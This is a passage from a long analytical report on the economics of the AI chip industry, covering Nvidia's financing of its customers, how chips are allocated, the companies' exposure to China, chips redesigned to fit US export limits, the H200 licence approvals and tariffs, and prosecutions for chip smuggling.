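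The circular explanation works better for data centres that won't open for some time. Nvidia's commitments to its own suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia therefore needs customers with enough money, buildings and electricity to use the huge amount of future production it has promised to pay for. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and now its interim chief executive, argues that the risk is limited because the company's equipment could serve other customers if a partner's plans changed (Fortune, 2026).

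That reassurance depends on other customers still wanting it. Kisner calls Nvidia "double exposed", because a fall in AI spending would reduce both its chip sales and the value of its investments. The guarantees would probably come due at the same time. Signs of this danger appeared in October 2026, when shares in the neoclouds CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN fell by 15 to 20% in a week and the yield on CoreWeave's bonds rose above 15%, according to Parekh.

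A rule that slowed the growth of AI could cost Nvidia much more than the lost chip sales, because Nvidia also invests in its customers. The more it invests in them, the more it loses from a rule that hurts them, even if the rule doesn't mention chips.

### Who gets the scarce chips?

Patel asked Huang about rumours that Nvidia favours smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, Crusoe and Lambda, and whether he accepted the description of Nvidia as "fracturing the market".

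Huang said that Nvidia asks customers for forecasts, but that they have to place orders, which it fills on a first-come, first-served basis. If a customer's data centre isn't ready, Nvidia may serve someone else first. He also said that Nvidia never sells to the highest bidder or raises a price it has already quoted, however high demand goes, because he wants customers to be able to rely on the company.

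Nvidia's accounts partly support the claim about prices. The company expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% in the quarter ending in January 2027, even though demand still exceeds supply. Shilov reports that Nvidia is revising its pricing for the next fiscal year because its costs are rising. A company trying to get as much as possible for each scarce chip would probably be charging more already, although a margin above 70% is still high.

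Even if Nvidia treats every order equally, it could still divide the market through its financing. A neocloud can't join the queue for chips without money and a building, and Nvidia helps some neoclouds get both. Huang told Patel that CoreWeave wouldn't exist without Nvidia's support and that Nscale and Nebius wouldn't be where they are. When Patel asked how that was compatible with not propping up neoclouds, Huang answered that they had come to Nvidia for help, and needed a business plan and some expertise of their own to get it.

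Smaller buyers have become more important. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia's data-centre revenue from customers other than hyperscalers was up 195% on a year earlier, which implies that their share of the total rose from about 31% to 44%. Revenue from hyperscalers grew by roughly 70%. The smaller buyers' share varies from quarter to quarter, and in August Kress, Nvidia's CFO, put it at about half (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*).

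A supplier trying to limit its largest customers' power would welcome this trend, but Nvidia may not have caused it. The hyperscalers are buying fewer Nvidia chips than they otherwise would because they have their own, and AI labs have raised enormous sums to spend on compute. Early deliveries of Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, show no clear preference either, since they are going to CoreWeave and Nebius but also to Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

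Patel and Huang disagreed about who ultimately uses Nvidia's chips. Patel argued that much of the compute in the large clouds goes to a few labs, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which can write their own low-level code and so don't depend on CUDA. Huang replied that there are tens of thousands of AI companies, and that most chips in the large clouds serve outside customers. Kress has since said that AI labs will provide about a quarter of Nvidia's business next year. This suggests that many of Nvidia's customers are too small to replace its software, though the figure may leave out some labs that rent Nvidia chips from cloud companies.

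This may explain why Nvidia uses such different methods at the same time. Free models and tools can keep small developers on CUDA, but leading labs can afford to leave. Nvidia offers those labs investments, guarantees and engineers. Huang said its engineers often double the speed of a lab's software.

### Google and Amazon

Google sells compute and also has a leading closed model, Gemini. Good free models would help its compute business but hurt Gemini. Google gives away smaller models, called Gemma, and keeps Gemini closed. This fits the idea that a supplier wants cheap models somewhat behind the frontier, but the wish to protect Gemini would be enough to explain it.

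Google is also selling TPUs to Gemini's competitors, after years of keeping the chips for itself. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a deal with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of TPU capacity. Google now earns money when its rivals succeed, and it has a stake in one of them, so its interests extend beyond Gemini. This is already a large business, with TPUs second only to Nvidia's chips in shipments. Google has little direct exposure to China because it has no cloud region on the mainland.

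Amazon ships far fewer chips and depends more on a single developer. It invested in Anthropic early, and if Huang is right, Anthropic accounts for all of Trainium's growth. Free models as good as Anthropic's would bring more customers to Amazon's cloud but reduce the value of its stake and perhaps ruin its best chip customer. Amazon therefore has mixed financial incentives regarding cheap models. In mainland China, local partners operate Amazon's two cloud regions.

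Google and Amazon have used the first method on Varian's list, which is to own the complement, or at least part of it. An owner can benefit from models without forcing down their price. Nvidia also owns parts of several developers, but it can give models away more easily because it has no closed model of its own to protect.

### AMD

AMD is in almost the same business as Nvidia but has about 5% of shipments, compared with Nvidia's 65%. If AMD paid for a free model that increased demand for chips, and each company's sales grew in proportion to its share, Nvidia would get 13 times as much of the extra business as AMD without contributing to the cost. AMD therefore has far more to gain from persuading existing customers to switch to its chips.

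In October 2025, as part of its main deal with OpenAI, AMD granted OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each as OpenAI installs AMD's chips and meets other conditions. Nvidia instead pays for a stake in OpenAI. Both arrangements influence which chips OpenAI uses, but AMD's depends much less on how many developers there are.

AMD's exposure to China is modest in dollars. In May 2025 it told investors that new US export limits would cost it about $1.5 billion in revenue that year.

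### Chipmakers, toolmakers and memory

TSMC makes chips for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, so it gains from the growth of AI whichever company wins. In his interview with Huang, Patel cited an estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis that AI would use 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity in 2026 and 86% in 2027. While that capacity is full, TSMC can easily replace an AI customer it refuses. TSMC's accounts show that China provided 11% of its revenue in 2024, and much of that came from chips for purposes other than AI.

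TSMC has little reason to give away models itself, since its customers already promote AI and it shares in the gains. Its greater risk is building factories that later stand empty. Huang told Patel that he spends much of his time persuading suppliers that demand will last, and that once TSMC is convinced, ASML will be too. Nvidia also backs this claim about demand with $390 billion of commitments.

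ASML has a different conflict of interest because its business depends much more on the number of chip factories than on the number of AI developers. It gains when China builds more factories, whether or not they make AI chips. China accounted for about 36% of ASML's sales in 2024, according to its annual report, a far larger share than at TSMC. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell extreme ultraviolet machines there, so Chinese customers buy older types. An export control that pushes China to produce its own chips could even bring ASML more orders, as long as governments let it ship the machines.

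The memory makers resemble TSMC. They can sell high-bandwidth memory to every designer of AI chips. US rules already restrict its sale to China, but Samsung and SK hynix have investments to protect there even if they sell no AI memory to Chinese customers, because both have large factories in China that make ordinary memory. Huang said that Micron invested heavily after he told its managers how much demand to expect, which again suggests that Nvidia's suppliers follow its forecasts.

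### Server builders and neoclouds

Server makers such as Foxconn, Dell and Supermicro earn money as long as someone keeps ordering servers, even if models are expensive and developers are few. Their profit margins are much smaller than Nvidia's, so they need to sell many servers to make a good profit. Their exposure to China is hard to judge from sales figures, because a server that a distributor buys in Singapore or Malaysia may be meant for a Chinese user.

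Neoclouds have the most immediate interest in cheap models, because their chips earn nothing while idle and their lenders still expect to be repaid. A neocloud with expensive debt loses more from turning away a customer than a chip designer does if it can sell to the next company in line. Where export rules permit remote access, some of those customers may be Chinese.

Fortune describes agreements in which Nvidia guarantees neoclouds a minimum payment, which could make it cheaper for them to turn away suspicious customers. Depending on the terms, a neocloud might still be paid for the servers left empty, and Nvidia would bear some of the loss. But the guarantee could just as easily encourage a neocloud to build more than it can fill with customers it knows well.

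Selling to neoclouds doesn't necessarily make Nvidia less dependent on the hyperscalers. CoreWeave's March 2025 IPO prospectus shows that Microsoft provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024. Much of what Nvidia sold to CoreWeave that year was therefore for a hyperscaler.

| Company or group | Business at stake | Exposure to China | Interest in cheap, widespread models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue in the latest quarter | Expects no sales of data-centre chips there next quarter | Strong, if leading labs can still afford to buy |
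| Google | About 22% of AI computing power shipped | Low | Mixed, because it sells Gemini |
| Amazon | About 5% of AI computing power shipped | Cloud regions run by local partners | Mixed, because of its Anthropic stake |
| AMD | About 5% of AI computing power shipped | Expected to lose $1.5 billion in 2025 | Positive, but Nvidia would gain more |
| TSMC | 72.5% of foundry revenue | 11% of revenue in 2024 | Gains from total demand |
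| ASML | All extreme ultraviolet machines | About 36% of sales in 2024 | Indirect |
| Memory makers | $16.3 billion of AI memory at the two largest in one quarter | Ordinary memory factories | Gains from total demand |
| Server builders | A small margin on a large volume | Often hidden behind distributors | Gains from total demand |
| Neoclouds | Part of Nvidia's $47.5 billion from smaller buyers | Remote customers | Strong, because idle chips earn nothing |

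VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call has Huang estimating that China could be worth about $50 billion a year. Sales of the H20, a reduced chip for the Chinese market, were only about $50 million that quarter. The $50 billion would be about 11% of Nvidia's current annual rate of sales. Nvidia can clearly set records without China, but it still has a large commercial interest in selling there.

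### Which predictions hold?

All of these companies gain when the world buys more compute, but hardly any of them pay to make models cheaper. Nvidia does so on a large scale, and CoreWeave once did so on a small scale by funding EleutherAI. The theory explains this fairly well. Giving away models makes most sense for a company that will get most of the resulting sales, and only Nvidia has a large enough share of the chip market to expect that.

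Nvidia's behaviour also fits the prediction that a chip supplier wants frontier developers to be rich and less advanced models to be cheap. It has invested far more in OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed models, than it appears to spend on Nemotron, its own family of open models. A company trying to make all models as cheap as possible would do the reverse.

There is less evidence that Nvidia has a plan to weaken large buyers. Nvidia supports neoclouds and benefits when they grow, but it also delivers its newest systems to hyperscalers and has guaranteed $105 billion for OpenAI's campus. Huang's denial doesn't settle the matter, since few executives would admit to holding back chips from their best customers. Records of what each customer ordered, when it was ready for the chips and what it offered to pay could settle it, but Nvidia doesn't publish them.

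The best-supported motive is the wish to keep developers on a particular company's chips, as shown by the OpenAI campus agreement and Huang's regret over Anthropic. It also explains Google's and Amazon's early investments and AMD's offer of shares. This differs somewhat from the software lock-in the theory describes. The labs can write code for several kinds of chip, so software alone no longer keeps them with one supplier, and suppliers are using money to keep them.

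Nvidia's motives for offering Nemotron are impossible to separate. A free model that runs well on its chips can increase demand for them, teach its engineers and keep programmers on CUDA, for a small fraction of Nvidia's profits. Nvidia would have to give up one of these benefits to show how much it values the others. For instance, it might help tune Nemotron for TPUs, which would widen the model's use but make Nvidia's chips easier to replace.

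## What happened when suppliers designed and sold chips to fit export limits?

BIS uses numerical limits to define which chips its export rules cover. A chip just above the limit earns nothing in China, while a version just below it may sell for nearly as much as the original. Chip designers therefore have a strong reason to look for the change that gets a chip under the limit and reduces its value least. Nvidia did this with the A800, H800 and H20, which were all legal when it introduced them.

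### The A800, H800 and H20

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if both its total processing performance was 4,800 or more and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600 GB/s. The newer H100 was well over both limits.

The export rule restricted only chips that met both a processing-speed threshold and a link-speed threshold, so Nvidia only had to change one. The A800 was an A100 with its chip-to-chip link slowed to 400 GB/s, and the H800 was an H100 with its link slowed to the same speed. For AI work, their processors were as fast as the originals.

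A slow link between chips matters most in training, when many chips have to exchange results constantly. But engineers can hide much of the delay by having the chips calculate while the data travels. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had used such methods to train its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about 2.8 million chip-hours. The slower link made no difference when running a model that fits on one chip.

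In October 2023 BIS dropped the link condition, so any data-centre chip scoring 4,800 or more needed a licence. It also began to limit performance density, a chip's score divided by its area in square millimetres, to stop companies from combining many small, fast chips. A second tier of restrictions started at a score of 2,400, or at 1,600 for denser chips.

The H20 scored 2,368, about 1% below the second tier, and its density was also low enough. This time Nvidia had to give up most of the processor's speed, but it kept the full 900 GB/s link and gave the chip more and faster memory than the H100.

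| Chip | Processing performance | Link between chips | Memory | Memory speed | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | 80 GB | 2,000 GB/s | Restricted from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | 80 GB | 2,000 GB/s | Restricted from October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 GB/s | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | Restricted from October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 GB/s | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | Restricted from October 2023 |
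| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | 96 GB | 4,000 GB/s | Licence needed from April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 GB/s | 141 GB | 4,800 GB/s | Licences possible from January 2026 |

Training depends mainly on arithmetic, so it takes nearly seven H20s to match one H100. But an H20 can generate text for a single user faster than an H100 can, because the chip has to read all the model's parameters from memory to produce each token (a word or part of one). If the parameters take up 70 GB, an H20 can read them at most 57 times a second and an H100 48 times. The H20's advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because it can then use each reading for several of them and arithmetic matters more.

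Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around the limit in a way that enabled AI, she would "control it the very next day." The government did not require a licence for the H20 until April 2025, under a different president. The new requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory or link speed, which the 2023 rule had not restricted.

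The A800 and H800 clearly defeated the purpose of the 2022 rule, since Chinese developers could keep buying leading processors for another year. The H20 is harder to judge. It was a poor chip for training, so the 2023 rule worked if it was meant to slow the training of new models, but not if it was meant to limit their use. BIS can add more conditions, but broader limits cover more ordinary products. The 2023 rule covered the RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, and Nvidia soon made a slower version for China too.

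### A limit drawn around existing chips

In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, so the company didn't have to redesign it. In January 2026 BIS began to consider licences for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900 and 6,000 GB/s, only just qualifies. Officials appear to have set the limits to fit chips they had already chosen to allow.

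The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's processing performance and faster memory. Export limits still bar Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips.

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded with a bill that would require the government to notify Congress of AI chip sales to adversaries. The bill would cover any chip at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). The next month, his committee approved a chip export bill by 42 votes to 2 (Roll Call, 2026).

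### What Nvidia earned in China

Nvidia's sales to Chinese companies doubled in the first full year after the October 2023 rule. The figures below come from Nvidia's *Segment Information*, which counts revenue by where the customer is headquartered.

| Year ending | Revenue from China and Hong Kong | Share of total revenue |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $12.3 billion | 20% |
| January 2025 | $25.0 billion | 19% |
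| January 2026 | $19.7 billion | 9% |

Older reports list revenue by billing address, with $7.1 billion in the year to January 2022 and $5.8 billion in the year after. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table. For example, revenue in the year to January 2025 was $17.1 billion on the old basis and $25.0 billion on the new one.

The April 2025 licence requirement left Nvidia with H20s and parts it could no longer sell. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* reports a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments. In the following quarter, H20 sales fell by $4 billion, according to The Standard's *AI giant Nvidia beats earnings expectations but shares fall*. The government granted some H20 licences in August 2025, but sales under them came to only about $60 million.

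Nvidia could afford the charge, about 3% of its operating income that year. But designing a chip to fit an export limit carries a financial risk. Nvidia can sell a blocked H100 to another customer, but few customers outside China wanted an H20, so a rule change made the stock almost worthless. A supplier with billions of dollars of such stock has an unusually strong reason to lobby against new limits.

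Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, in the quarter to October 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), the company has since stopped shipping them, and its forecast for the next quarter includes none. The forecast by itself isn't strong evidence that sales have stopped, because Nvidia also assumed no data-centre compute revenue from China in its August forecast, made after the $2.4 billion quarter had begun.

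The licensed chips were only part of what Chinese companies bought. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that customers in China and Hong Kong accounted for about 9.5% of Nvidia's revenue that quarter, or $11 billion. Subtracting the Hopper chips leaves about $8.6 billion. Nvidia's worldwide revenue from everything except data centres, including gaming cards and car chips, was only $8.2 billion, according to secwatch.observer, so Chinese customers must also have bought other data-centre products.

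The products did not necessarily go to China, since Lenovo, for example, builds servers for customers in many countries. But some may have gone to data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent computing power to Chinese AI developers. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, wrote in November that Nvidia "did nothing to assuage growing concerns" about such sales.

### China's refusals

The Chinese government also limited sales. In July 2025, soon after the US government said it would allow H20 exports again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip, which Nvidia denied. In September, the regulator told large Chinese technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China.

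In July 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States should sell enough chips for Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. A government was adopting the sellers' argument that exports lock in customers. This gave China a reason to refuse American chips, because an official who believed him would want developers to use Huawei's instead, even if they were worse.

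China has been inconsistent about the H200. In January 2026, press reports said it had approved a first batch of several hundred thousand chips, but in February Nvidia still didn't know whether China would allow any imports. By May, the US Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chip. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July that shipments had begun but were "very few", according to Shepardson and Freifeld.

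The $2.4 billion quarter that followed represents 80,000 to 96,000 H200s at an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 per chip. Patrick Moorhead, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told CNBC that sales had been limited because Beijing hadn't authorized imports. If he is right, low sales in early 2026 are weak evidence of how strict the US licences were.

### Do H200s for China displace chips for US buyers?

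Critics of the H200 decision argue that American companies are waiting for chips while Nvidia makes them for China. Nvidia said in December 2025 that licensed sales would have no effect on its supply to US customers. The January 2026 rule requires exporters to certify something similar, and limits the total computing power of each product sent to China to half of what US customers have received.

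The effect of H200 sales to China on other buyers depends on whether the chips already exist. Selling H200s already in stock doesn't reduce the production of anything else. Making new ones requires TSMC's 4-nanometre manufacturing, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, which Blackwell chips also need. New H200s compete less directly with Vera Rubin, which uses a newer manufacturing process and memory. While any of these inputs is scarce, a promise that new production for China won't affect other buyers is hard to believe.

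The first sales probably came largely from existing stock. Nvidia says some products can take more than twelve months to manufacture, and it sold these chips less than a year after Trump's decision. Tom's Hardware also mentions reports that Nvidia had prepared 82,000 chips for China, which is close to the estimate above.

Larger sales would matter more, but they would still be small compared with the whole market. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so even 580,000 of them would be less than a third of the roughly two million H100-equivalents of TPUs shipped in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

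### The licence records

On 19 November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published confidential records of licence applications for China. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that Nvidia and AMD asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips and that BIS approved more than 879,000. The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026. According to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026), almost 580,000 of the approved chips were Nvidia's, which leaves about 300,000 for AMD.

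Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) lists approvals of 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four companies account for 31% of the approved chips, and all are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, though the Pentagon added some approved buyers only after BIS had cleared their licences. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said that such companies had received over 30% of the chips "sent to China", but the records cover approvals, and in May they still listed the shipments as "approved, not shipped".

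More troublingly, Mast said that Nvidia's applications also included Maginfra and New Matrix, which he called suspected "smuggling fronts". The New York Times had investigated both earlier in November. According to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), the newspaper found that the Commerce Department had cleared New Matrix, a Beijing firm with an empty office and ties to a blacklisted company, to assemble H200 servers. Neither firm answered CNBC's requests for comment. An empty office doesn't prove smuggling, but it should have prompted questions. The committee says that every application from Nvidia and AMD listed the risk of diversion as "low".

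These ratings came from the applicants, who wanted the sales to go through. Because the ratings never varied, they didn't help officials decide which applications to examine, so the check depended on what BIS found out for itself. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said BIS seemed to have approved the licences "with little scrutiny".

Nvidia replied that the review had taken more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, pointed out that BIS had approved only about one chip in four. That suggests some restraint, but less than it seems if companies asked for more chips than they expected to get. The approval rate also doesn't show that BIS chose the right buyers.

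### The government's share of the sales

The US government asked for a share of the revenue from both the H20 and the H200. In August 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD would pay 15% of their revenue from H20 and MI308 sales in China. He said he had first asked for 20%.

The 15% arrangement had no clear legal form. Nvidia told investors that month that officials expected to receive 15% or more, but that the government hadn't published a regulation requiring it. On $60 million of H20 sales, the government's 15% share would have been only $9 million. Nvidia's annual account of the licences mentions the sales but no payment to the government.

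Lawyers objected to the payments because the US Constitution forbids taxes on goods exported from any state and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for licence applications. The government could argue that the companies had agreed to pay, but a payment made to get a licence is hardly voluntary. It might have a better answer to the constitutional objection, since chips that travel directly from Taiwan to China are not exported from a US state, but the ban on fees has no such exception.

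For the H200, the government found a sturdier way to collect money on sales to China. The export licence requires an inspection in the United States, so a chip made in Taiwan must enter the US before it goes to China. On entry it incurs a 25% tariff, which Trump imposed in January 2026 under a law that allows him to restrict imports on national security grounds.

The Constitution permits import tariffs, but critics can argue that this tariff is effectively an export tax, because the chips enter the country only to leave it again. A court may never decide the question, because Nvidia and AMD, which have the clearest right to sue, need the government's permission to sell the chips.

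No H200 had reached a Chinese buyer by late February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026), so the tariff could have raised very little before the summer. It would raise about $600 million on the later $2.4 billion of sales if customs officers valued the chips at their sale price and gave no refund when the chips left the country.

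### Does a regulator paid per sale want more sales?

A government that takes a percentage of each sale earns more when it approves more of them. In a shortage, it can have a stronger financial interest in selling to China than the supplier does. Suppose Nvidia has a gross margin of 75% and pays the 25% tariff itself. It keeps $75 of every $100 in sales to an American customer but only $50 from a Chinese one, so at equal prices it should prefer the American customer. The government exempts chips for US data centres from the tariff, so it collects the $25 only if the chip goes to China.

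In principle, a tax could also discourage harmful sales, as a pollution tax does. But the rate would have to reflect the harm each chip might do, and Trump reached 15% by bargaining.

The Trump administration first defended H20 sales as harmless. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in August 2025 that the chip raised no national security concerns, and Trump called it obsolete. That defence doesn't work for the H200, which is much faster. The administration has defended H200 sales by arguing that China still can't buy the best American products and that the sales support American jobs. BIS also told CNBC that licensing decisions involve several government agencies.

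The last point matters most, because other agencies could stop BIS from approving sales for the wrong reasons. But The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people, that Kessler pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on the same report, says he sometimes did so over other agencies' objections.

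There is little evidence that he did it for the money. The tariff goes to the Treasury and doesn't add to BIS's budget, and $600 million a quarter is about 0.05% of federal revenue. Trump's support for the sales is a simpler explanation. The Treasury itself helped write the November 2026 rule on remote access, which restricts exports further.

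## What does the enforcement record show?

Smugglers don't apply for licences, so export controls also depend on whether BIS and prosecutors can catch people who lie about where chips are going. US authorities have won guilty pleas and large penalties from resellers and from companies that sell design software, tools or parts. But no US agency has announced a penalty against Nvidia, AMD or any other designer of AI chips for the diversion of its products.

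### Guilty pleas and settlements

| Date | Company or person | Place in the supply chain | Value of sales | Violation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Seagate | Hard-drive maker | $1.1 billion | Unlicensed sales to Huawei | $300 million penalty |
| July 2025 | Cadence Design Systems | Seller of chip-design software | About $45 million | Sales to a Chinese military university | Agreed to plead guilty and pay over $140 million |
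| October 2025 | Alan Hsu and Hao Global | Reseller | At least $160 million | Smuggling H100 and H200 chips | Guilty pleas |
| February 2026 | Applied Materials | Toolmaker | About $126 million | Unlicensed shipments to SMIC through South Korea | $252 million penalty |

Cadence's customer was the National University of Defense Technology, which the United States had put on its Entity List in 2015. American companies need a licence to sell controlled goods to anyone on that list. The university ordered under another name, but employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary knew who the customer was. Cadence, Seagate and Applied Materials all dealt with restricted buyers directly or through a subsidiary, so investigators could look for evidence in the sellers' files.

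Hsu's case involved AI chips and was part of Operation Gatekeeper, which the Justice Department announced on 8 December 2025. Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, exported or tried to export the chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers. Prosecutors also charged Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, and allege that Gong's associates replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, Sandkyan.

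President Trump's decision to allow H200 sales came on the same day as the Operation Gatekeeper announcement. Legal sales might reduce H200 smuggling more than prosecutions do, because a company that can buy a chip openly has little reason to pay a smuggler extra. But smugglers can still make money on the newer chips that remain restricted.

### Open cases and restrictions

No court had ruled on the following allegations when the authorities or the press made them public.

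| Date | Company or person | Place in the supply chain | Value | Allegation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Three men in Singapore | Server buyers | $390 million | Fraud against server suppliers | Charged; police still investigating in mid-2025 |
| April 2025 | TSMC | Foundry | Not public | Making chips that ended up in a Huawei processor | Possible penalty of $1 billion or more; none announced by the end of 2025 |
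| December 2025 | Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong | Technology businesses | Not separately stated | Conspiracy to export or smuggle Nvidia chips | Charged |
| March 2026 | Wally Liaw, Steven Chang and Willy Sun | Server maker and broker | $2.5 billion bought; at least $510 million diverted | Conspiracy to break export law, smuggle and defraud the United States | Liaw awaiting trial and Chang a fugitive in December 2026 |
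| March 2026 | Stanley Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy English | Chip buyers | Millions of dollars | Conspiracy to smuggle chips through Thailand | Charged |
| November 2026 | Megaspeed and six other Asian firms | Cloud company and related firms | Not stated | Risk of diversion | On the Entity List |
| December 2026 | Sam Shao | Financier and owner of alleged front companies | More than 1,000 servers | The same three conspiracies as Liaw and Chang | Fugitive |

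The largest criminal case centres on Wally Liaw, a co-founder of a server maker. The indictment doesn't name the server maker, but Broadband Breakfast's *3 Men Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle U.S. AI to China* (2026) identifies it as Super Micro Computer (Supermicro). According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, told executives of a Southeast Asian company to order servers as if for its own use, and that company then had the servers repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China.

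The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors don't give a total for the servers that went to China, but they say at least $510 million worth went there over a few weeks in April and May 2025.

Supermicro isn't a defendant, and prosecutors describe its compliance staff as victims of the deception. When those staff came to audit the servers in August 2025, they allegedly found thousands of non-working dummy copies of machines that were already in China. The U.S. Department of Justice says the conspirators used some of the same dummies to prepare for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers.

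If the allegations are true, Supermicro's compliance staff had to find out where the servers were while a board member in charge of business development was helping to hide them. The customer's purchases averaged about $1.25 billion a year, nearly 6% of Supermicro's $22 billion in fiscal 2025 sales, so the sales side of the business had a good reason to keep the customer.

Prosecutors in the Singapore case also treated the suppliers as victims, charging the three men with lying to Dell and Supermicro about who would use the servers. The charge was fraud because Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls as its own law. The servers went on to Malaysia, and Singapore's authorities had to ask other governments to help find out where they ended up.

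In 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC. TSMC had apparently made the chip for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that denied doing any business with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and notified the US government. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

In the Thai case, the defendants tried to buy the chips from a California hardware company, according to *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* (2026), a notice from Maryland's intelligence-sharing centre, MCAC.

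### What a seller has to know

The lack of cases against AI chip designers could mean that they obey the law, or that investigators haven't looked hard enough. It also results from how the law divides responsibility. A company that exports a controlled chip to China without a licence can face a civil penalty even for an honest mistake. But if it legally sells the chip to a server maker, and a later buyer sends it to China, the company is generally liable only if it knew.

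Export regulations define knowledge to include both certainty and an "awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer this awareness from a seller's conscious disregard of facts or "willful avoidance" of them. To win a criminal conviction, prosecutors must also prove that the seller broke the law wilfully.

The definition therefore doesn't protect a seller who ignores an obvious warning. BIS calls such warnings red flags, and in its guidance it tells exporters not to "self-blind" by cutting off information that would normally reach them. But under the same guidance, a seller who sees no red flags has no general duty to check what the customer says. So the law discourages sellers from ignoring evidence they already have, but gives them much less reason to look for more.

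Suppose a company can earn $30,000 on each of ten servers. Checking every buyer would cost $2,000 per server and reveal that one buyer planned to send its server to China. The company would then earn $250,000 instead of $300,000, because it would spend $20,000 on checks and have to give up one sale. If it didn't check and nothing looked suspicious, it would probably have broken no law.

During a shortage, a lost sale matters less, but checking still costs money, and an investigator may still find the results in the company's files later.

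A company can also arrange its business so that someone else learns awkward information first. Nvidia has a good commercial reason to sell through intermediaries, but as a result it often has no contract with the final user. Huang told senators in December 2026 that diversion probably happened at the level of a "customer's customer's customer", according to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026).

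Huang's opening statement to the Senate followed the legal standard closely. He said he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed was diverting or would divert" them to China (quoted in Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He could be right even if Nvidia's customers diverted many chips.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out AI chips, was founded only in 2023. In *Nvidia*, a fiercely critical essay, Dubitsky (2026) cites a Bloomberg analysis of customs records showing that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, received at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, including roughly 136,000 GPUs. Dubitsky also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba's Singapore arm lent Speedmatrix money and took its entire business as collateral.

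Megaspeed was suspected of sending some of its chips to China. The Commerce Department began looking into this in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). Having a Chinese lender and Chinese customers wouldn't have made the business illegal, since export rules then allowed a good deal of remote access to chips.

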